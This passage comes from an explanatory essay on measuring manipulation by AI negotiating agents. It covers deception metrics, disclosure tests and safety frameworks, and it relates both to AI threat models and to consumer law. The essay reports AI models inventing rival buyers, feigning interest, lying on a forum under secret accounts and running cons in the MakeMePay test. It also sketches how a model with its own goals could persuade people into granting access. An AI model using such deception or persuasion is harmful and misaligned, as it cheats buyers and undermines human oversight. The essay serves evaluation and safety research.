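But the cues may still have had some effect. The model told to manipulate was ahead on all 12 outcomes, though sometimes by only a fraction of a percentage point. These outcomes are not independent, because the same people contributed to several of them, but such a consistent pattern would be surprising if the instruction did nothing. In the policy studies, the share of people whose views flipped was about 3 percentage points higher with this model. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −3 to 9 points, so the effect could be large enough to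 matter in an election.

The three significant differences were in finance and health, where nobody counted the cues. The goal-only model had also been told not to deceive, so the other model's advantage could have come from deception rather than fear or guilt. To separate these explanations, a researcher could give both models the same rule about deception and label the cues in every topic.

People's ratings differed little despite the extra cues. In the policy studies, the model told to manipulate scored 3.50 out of 5 for giving a balanced view, compared with 3.70 for the model given only a goal. For helpfulness, they scored 4.24 and 4.25, respectively.

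Akbulut and colleagues also looked at which cues appeared in conversations where people changed their minds or acted. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while maligning others and sowing doubt about other sources were associated with more. This doesn't show that guilt backfires, because a model may turn to guilt when someone is already refusing to budge. The researchers didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested, so some could be due to chance. They had also fixed a data-filtering error that affected an earlier version of these results. An experiment could give a firmer answer about guilt by randomly assigning people to talk to a model allowed to use guilt but no other cue, or to one allowed to use none.

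### Comparing the listener's beliefs with the facts

The true but misleading remark about the picture shows why evaluators also need to look at what the buyer ends up believing. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, propose a measure called belief misalignment. It requires a list of facts that the agent knows, each true (1) or false (0), and the listener's belief about each one before and after the conversation:

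belief misalignment = (total error after − total error before) / number of the agent's messages

The total error is the sum of the gaps between each belief and the truth. The score is positive if the listener ended up further from the truth and negative if they ended up closer. Abdulhai and colleagues record beliefs as 0 or 1, but the formula also works with probabilities. The next table applies the formula to the coded negotiation, with invented beliefs for the buyer.

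| Fact | Truth | Belief before | Belief after | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp is new | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Another buyer is coming at five | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | +0.6 |
| The picture has no faults | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| The seller would take $200 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.4 |

The error rises by 0.8 in total, and dividing by six messages gives a score of 0.13. An evaluator who accepts bluffing about limits can drop the last row, which lowers the score to 0.07. The remark about the picture now counts against the agent. Lewis and colleagues found that their trained agents pretended to be interested in worthless books, and this would also count against an agent if the list included what each object was worth to it.

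Abdulhai and colleagues tested belief misalignment on conversations between language models, which played roles including a house seller, a charity worker and players dividing up books, hats and balls. An LLM estimated the listener's beliefs. Twenty people rated how deceptive the speaker was in 60 of the conversations. The correlation with their ratings was 0.788 for belief misalignment, 0.738 for the total amount of belief change in any direction, 0.672 for an LLM judge's count of deceptive messages, 0.609 for a count of false statements, and 0.584 for the judge's rating of deceptiveness. The 95% confidence interval for belief misalignment's correlation runs from about 0.67 to 0.87, so 60 conversations are too few to establish that it tracks people's ratings better than total belief change does.

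One example shows why the direction of belief change matters. A house seller truthfully tells a buyer that there is no garage and no basement, correcting two false beliefs. Belief misalignment is −0.67, which correctly identifies the seller as honest. A measure of total belief change gives the seller a high deception score because the buyer's beliefs changed a lot.

Another example, meant to show that the measure detects omissions, reveals a weakness. A charity worker says nothing about the size of the charity's team or how many children it has helped, and the donor is wrong about both. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute the score of 0.25 to these omissions, but the donor held both false beliefs from the start, so they add nothing to a score based on change. The score rose because of two other facts, one of which was a planned community kitchen. The LLM recorded that the donor no longer believed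 in the kitchen, although the worker had talked about it for most of the conversation.

A seller can therefore keep quiet about a fault and score zero if the buyer already assumes there isn't one. Reporting the buyer's final errors as well as the change would expose this. Reporting each fact separately would also help, because in the television example the truth about the lamp cancels most of the lie about the rival. Dividing by the number of messages is also a problem, because adding six friendly messages that changed no beliefs would have halved the agent's score.

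Abdulhai and colleagues also used the measure as a training signal. A small house-selling model trained to minimize it scored 0.11 on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, compared with 0.49 for a standard instruction-tuned model, which they describe as a 77.6% reduction in deception. However, the original scores for this task ran from about −1 to 0.5. If that range was mapped linearly onto the new scale, a seller that changed no beliefs would score 0.67, and a score of 0.49 would mean that buyers ended up slightly better informed. Training would then have made a fairly informative seller very informative. The trained model's average task reward was 0.40, compared with 0.53 for the standard model, so the training may have made it worse at the task.

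The measurement also depends on which facts the buyer's beliefs are checked against. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a seller who truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms, which leads the buyer to assume that it has many bedrooms. Checking beliefs about bathrooms but not bedrooms would show only that the buyer's beliefs had become more accurate, and would miss the assumption about bedrooms. The researchers left such linked facts out of their tests because human raters would have found them hard to judge.

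### Asking again after full disclosure

An evaluator can also tell the buyer what the agent did and ask whether they still want the deal. This test follows Alan Strudler's idea, which Noggle quotes, that an influence is manipulative if it works "only because the person is unaware" of how it works. If the buyer would still pay $235, the invented rival probably made no difference to the sale.

Suppose 200 buyers have agreed to pay $235 but haven't yet handed over the money. The researcher tells all of them that they are free to withdraw, and also tells a random half that nobody else was coming at five. If 30% of the informed buyers withdraw and 10% of the others do, the disclosure undid 20% of the sales in the informed group. Telling other groups about the line on the screen instead would show which piece of information mattered more.

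The 20% is an inexact measure of how many sales depended on the lie. Some buyers may withdraw because they don't want to deal with a liar, even if the lie didn't affect their decision to buy. Others may stick with a decision they would not have made with full information, which may be one reason so few people in Salvi and colleagues' experiment gave up their e-book.

The evaluator also has to decide what full disclosure includes. Almost any buyer would refuse to pay $235 after learning that the seller would take $192.50, even if the seller had never lied or applied pressure. A test that revealed reservation prices would count nearly all successful bargaining as manipulation. It makes more sense to tell the buyer about false statements, hidden faults and concealed goals, but not about limits both sides are entitled to keep private.

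Disclosure does little to detect pressure, because a buyer who gave in to a guilt trip already knows what the seller typed. The researcher may detect it better by asking buyers the next day, when the awkwardness has passed, whether they still want the television at $235. The researcher could then compare the answers of buyers who read the complaint about the seller's patience with the answers of those who received the same offers without it.

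## Judging whether the results amount to a safety risk

An AI agent that invents a rival buyer may cost the real buyer $20 on a used television. That wrongs the buyer, but people who work on AI safety usually worry about larger harms, such as mass fraud or people losing control of AI systems. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues close their comparison of AI with expert persuaders by asking "on whose behalf this capability will be exercised". An AI could persuade people on behalf of a shop, a criminal, nobody in particular or itself. Each case would lead to harm through a different chain of events, so a measurement that helps assess one may be nearly useless for another.

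### A shop that exploits its customers

A shop tells its agent to get the best price it can. The agent finds that customers pay more when they believe its claims about a false deadline or an invented rival buyer. The shop then uses these tactics on everyone who opens the chat window. At an extra $20 a sale, 100,000 sales bring in $2 million more than honest bargaining would have.

This chain is least likely to hold when customers can compare prices. If another shop sells the same television for $230, a story about a rival won't persuade someone who checks to pay $260. The risk is greater for things without an obvious market price, such as second-hand furniture or a flat. An evaluator should compare an honest agent with a dishonest one both when buyers can easily see other prices and when they can't. The difference in price and the buyers' false beliefs are both direct evidence of this kind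 of harm. Ratings are much weaker evidence, because most of the people whom Salvi and colleagues' chatbots steered towards sponsored books didn't notice the steering.

### Fraud and propaganda

Someone who wants to use a model for fraud or propaganda has to get it to cooperate, reach a target, keep the target talking, and turn the conversation into money or votes. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* tests the first of these steps with a framework called APE. The model under test argues for a harmful position, a second model plays a user with an initial belief, and a third checks whether the messages contain an attempt to persuade. APE counts an attempt even if it would convince nobody, which makes sense for measuring misuse because a refusal stops the process at the first step.

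Getting people to reply is usually the hardest step, but a low reply rate limits fraud less than it limits propaganda. Suppose a criminal sends a million messages, 2% of people answer, and 1% of those send $500. The criminal gets $100,000 from 200 victims, which is enough to make the fraud worthwhile, whereas changing 200 votes out of a million would rarely decide an election. To estimate either harm, an evaluator needs to know both how persuasive a conversation is and what share of people would have one.

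### Manipulation that nobody asked for

A developer can also produce a manipulative agent by accident. If the developer rewards the agent for sales or good ratings, and some misleading messages score higher than honest ones, training makes those messages more common. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an early essay on the subject, advises developers not to fine-tune models on naive customer feedback. Customers often give feedback before they can know that the agent misled them, and a buyer who believes in the invented rival might even thank the agent for the warning.

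The developer's best chance to break this chain is before release, when it can run the same negotiations with the agent from before and after training and compare the two versions' propensity to use manipulative cues and rates of false statements. Small changes are hard to detect. In the best-known comparison from El and Zou's experiment, the share of misleading sales pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. If the pitches were independent, detecting a rise of that size with 80% power would take roughly 36,000 pitches from each version, so a shop that tests its agent on a few hundred conversations would miss it.

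### A model with goals of its own

The last possibility is that a model acquires a goal nobody gave it and needs money, access or permission to reach it. The model talks someone into providing what it needs, and nobody else steps in. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) argues that superhuman skill at manipulation would be central to many of the most likely early ways for AI to take over. The essay, written for the research organization Forethought, also covers harms short of a takeover, such as people believing false things when they have important decisions to make about AI. *Risks from AI persuasion* offers a rough guess that society-wide persuasion would play a significant part in a quarter of the scenarios in which misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe, and that nearly all of those scenarios would involve some deception.

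The first step, in which the model acquires the goal, is the least certain. After that, much depends on how many people have to agree. When two people must approve and they decide independently, a model with a 10% chance of persuading each has a 1% chance of persuading both. But their decisions may not be independent. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* points out that a model could try to influence a person's allies and sources of information at the same time. Asking a second AI to argue against the first would help only to the extent that debates between AIs favour the truth, which remains uncertain.

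Bargaining scores are a poor guide to whether an agent is a safety risk. An agent that gets strangers to pay $20 more may still be unable to talk an administrator into breaking a rule. How often an agent deceives people without being told to is more relevant, because it bears on whether the agent would try to do this.

### Why sceptics expect little effect

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that AI persuades people in experiments but argues that getting someone's attention is much harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which may explain why the saving is modest even though generating the text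 costs almost nothing.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost badly. Polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas late converts to the Republicans would have made the polls overestimate them. One campaign used chatbots to canvass voters by text message, and 1.7% of the voters replied. Of those, 10 to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is at most about three in every thousand voters contacted.

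Foreign propaganda seems to have fared no better. Tadepalli notes that OpenAI's first report on influence operations covered five campaigns, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

The reply rate is the most convincing part of this evidence. In the contest with expert persuaders, a conversation with AI moved opinions by 12.9 points out of 100, but if only 1.7% of voters have such a conversation, the average voter moves by about 0.2 points. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a commentary on a feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people, about 0.9%, were willing to discuss politics with an AI.

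The election result is much weaker evidence. Advertisements differ from conversations, and a party can lose for many reasons even if its advertisements help a little. Voters also hear from both sides, so two equally persuasive campaigns could cancel each other out, which would make AI persuasion hard to see in the result but would also limit the harm.

*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) tries to weigh the experiments against the lack of visible effects. Linch counts skills such as building relationships and leading movements as persuasion, and places current AI between the median person and the median professional. This estimate gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments. Linch's later essay adds that industries built on persuasion have adopted language models about as fast as other office work has, and much more slowly than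 software engineering. One would expect faster adoption if the models were already better than professional persuaders at many tasks.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly notes that AI persuaded people most in long conversations full of information, and that it is unclear whether people would have such conversations outside an experiment. Velez and colleagues' eight-week study gives this doubt some support, since a secretly instructed assistant hardly changed people's opinions.

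### Why a sales chat is different

Tadepalli limits the argument to politics and social media, and it doesn't carry over easily to sales. Someone who opens a chat to buy a television has already given the agent their attention and wants the television enough to keep reading. Unless the buyer also has an agent, nobody in the conversation is arguing the other side.

Buyers may also argue less with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to a person and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought it was an AI argued less and were more likely to adopt its view. In earlier interviews and surveys, many people had described AI as having no real opinions or only fixed ones, so there seemed little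 point in trying to change its mind. A buyer who assumes that someone programmed the $245 into the agent may stop haggling for the same reason. The effect could be weaker when money is at stake, since the buyer has more to gain from arguing.

The lack of visible harm is also less reassuring in sales than in politics. Elections have polls and public vote counts. Nobody publishes the lowest price a seller would have taken, so a hundred thousand people could each pay $20 too much without any sign of it in public data. Only the company that runs the agent has both the conversations and the sellers' limits.

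Linch adds that experiments may understate what models can do because researchers can't ethically let them lie freely. When OpenAI had contractors compare GPT-4o's arguments with human ones from the forum ChangeMyView, the model ranked at about the 78th percentile. Researchers in Zurich later ran secret GPT-4o accounts on the forum, which ranked at about the 98th. The accounts lied readily, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. The two tests measured different things, though, so lying may not explain the gap. People on the forum had also asked for arguments against their opinions, which makes it an unusually easy place to persuade anyone. But in that respect, the forum resembles a sales chat more than an election campaign does.

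Models are also improving. Linch expects AI to surpass the best human persuaders before long, meaning it would be a better politician than Bill Clinton, not that it would work like a hypnotist. Recent progress has made Linch somewhat less confident that AI will reach this level before it can do all of its own research. If the forecast is even roughly right, a result for one model will soon be out of date, and evaluators will need to repeat their tests with each release.

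The sceptics therefore have the stronger case on elections, at least for now. A negotiating agent is most likely to cause harm by exploiting customers, and most of that harm would be small for each person.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

AI developers turn test results into decisions by setting thresholds in advance. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covered models go through automated tests before release. A group of senior staff reviews the results and either concludes whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for more thorough testing. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, and a board committee oversees them.

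OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and graded each risk from low to critical. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the April 2025 version, which tracks a capability only if AI could plausibly cause severe harm through it and tests can measure it. The harm must also be one that the tools of 2021 could not have caused, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

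OpenAI says persuasion doesn't meet these criteria but doesn't specify which ones it fails. The harm from a dishonest shop is clearly not severe enough. If its agent cost each customer $20, it would need ten billion sales to do $200 billion in damage. Propaganda that swung a national election might be severe enough, but people ran effective propaganda campaigns long before 2021, and the damage might be neither immediate nor irreversible.

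OpenAI now deals with persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures focus on politics, and none sets a level of persuasive skill at which OpenAI would withhold a model. OpenAI's list of capabilities for further research still covers some of the concern about models with their own goals. The list includes undermining safeguards through deception and carrying out long tasks unaided, with "successful social engineering attacks when needed".

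Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the new version also no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). This matters for negotiating agents because a shop might well build one by fine-tuning a general model on sales, and El and Zou's models became less truthful during fine-tuning.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company would revise the framework, mainly because of advances in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which assessed the company's Astra model on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 version.

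### The MakeMePay test

When OpenAI still tracked persuasion, it used a test called MakeMePay that resembles a negotiation. One model plays a con artist and another plays the "mark", who has $100 and can give away some or all of it. Sherwood News reports that OpenAI's o1 got a payment about 25% of the time before the company added safety measures and about 11% afterwards. Inspect Evals' *Make Me Pay* makes the test available for any model.

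The fall from 25% to 11% may mean only that o1 became less willing to run a con, not that it became less persuasive. If so, someone who got round the safety measures could recover much of the lost performance. For the risks it still tracks, OpenAI's current framework addresses this problem by testing versions of a model that almost never refuse.

A larger problem is that the mark is not a person. As in Sadab and colleagues' tournament, the result depends heavily on who holds the money, so a more suspicious mark could lower o1's score without any change in o1. A payment rate also leaves out the amount, so a con artist who asks for $2 may score higher than one who asks for $50. The rate would be more informative alongside a control condition that measures how often the mark gives money in response to a plain request.

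AIChief's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Excels at Persuading AIs for Virtual Donations* reports that GPT-4.5 was good at getting donations and beat o3-mini by ten percentage points at coaxing out a secret codeword. OpenAI still did not rate it "high" for persuasion. That was reasonable, because taking imaginary money from another model is weak evidence that it could take real money from people.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

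In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale. The manipulation results in the Gemini 3 Pro model card came from experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, and the company judged that the model had not reached the threshold.

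The experiments alone can't establish whether the results amount to a safety risk. Akbulut and colleagues couldn't ethically cause severe harm, so they measured much milder outcomes. The model changed people's minds about policy more often than the cards did, but someone still has to judge whether that gap could lead to severe harm outside an experiment. That depends on how many people would have such conversations, which is the question the sceptics raise. Akbulut and colleagues also point out that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society.

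In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic recognized the potential risks of highly persuasive models but set no threshold for them, because it did not think anyone understood the capability well enough yet. Anthropic had already tested for persuasiveness, and Linch cites a 2024 study by Durmus and colleagues that found Claude 3 about as persuasive as people.

### What the law forbids

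Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques which appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The ban applies only if the technique causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban, which also requires significant harm, covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

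Under the Act's recitals, significant harm can be financial and can build up over time. A person who pays $20 too much for a television because of an invented rival buyer has probably not suffered significant harm. A tenant who agrees to pay €200 a month more than they can afford, because a letting agent's chatbot invented another applicant, may well have. The Act also refers to harm to groups, so a regulator could argue that 100,000 small overcharges together amount to significant harm, but a court might not agree.

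Developers of general-purpose models can voluntarily sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety chapter agree to assess harmful manipulation as one of four main risks. The code defines this as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. One lie about a television falls well outside that definition. OpenAI has signed, so it has to assess manipulation under the code even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion. The code doesn't require this of the shop that deploys the model.

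Consumer law fits the invented rival much better. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a business misleads a consumer if it gives false information that is likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The consumer doesn't have to suffer significant harm. The directive also bans some practices outright. A seller may not try to force a quick decision by falsely claiming that a product will be available only for a very limited time, or tell a consumer that the seller's job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy, even if that is true. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, which include false statements that matter to the decision and are likely to mislead a reasonable customer.

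A shop whose agent invents a rival buyer could therefore break consumer law with only $20 at stake, while staying well below the AI Act's threshold. This holds even if nobody told the agent to lie, because the test is the likely effect on the customer. These consumer rules usually don't cover a private person selling one old television through an agent, so the buyer would have to rely on the general law of fraud or misrepresentation.

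In either case, someone has to show that the rival buyer didn't exist. The buyer has only the message saying that another buyer is coming at five. The proof would be in the agent's notes, so the rule is much easier to enforce if the law or the platform requires sellers to keep those notes.
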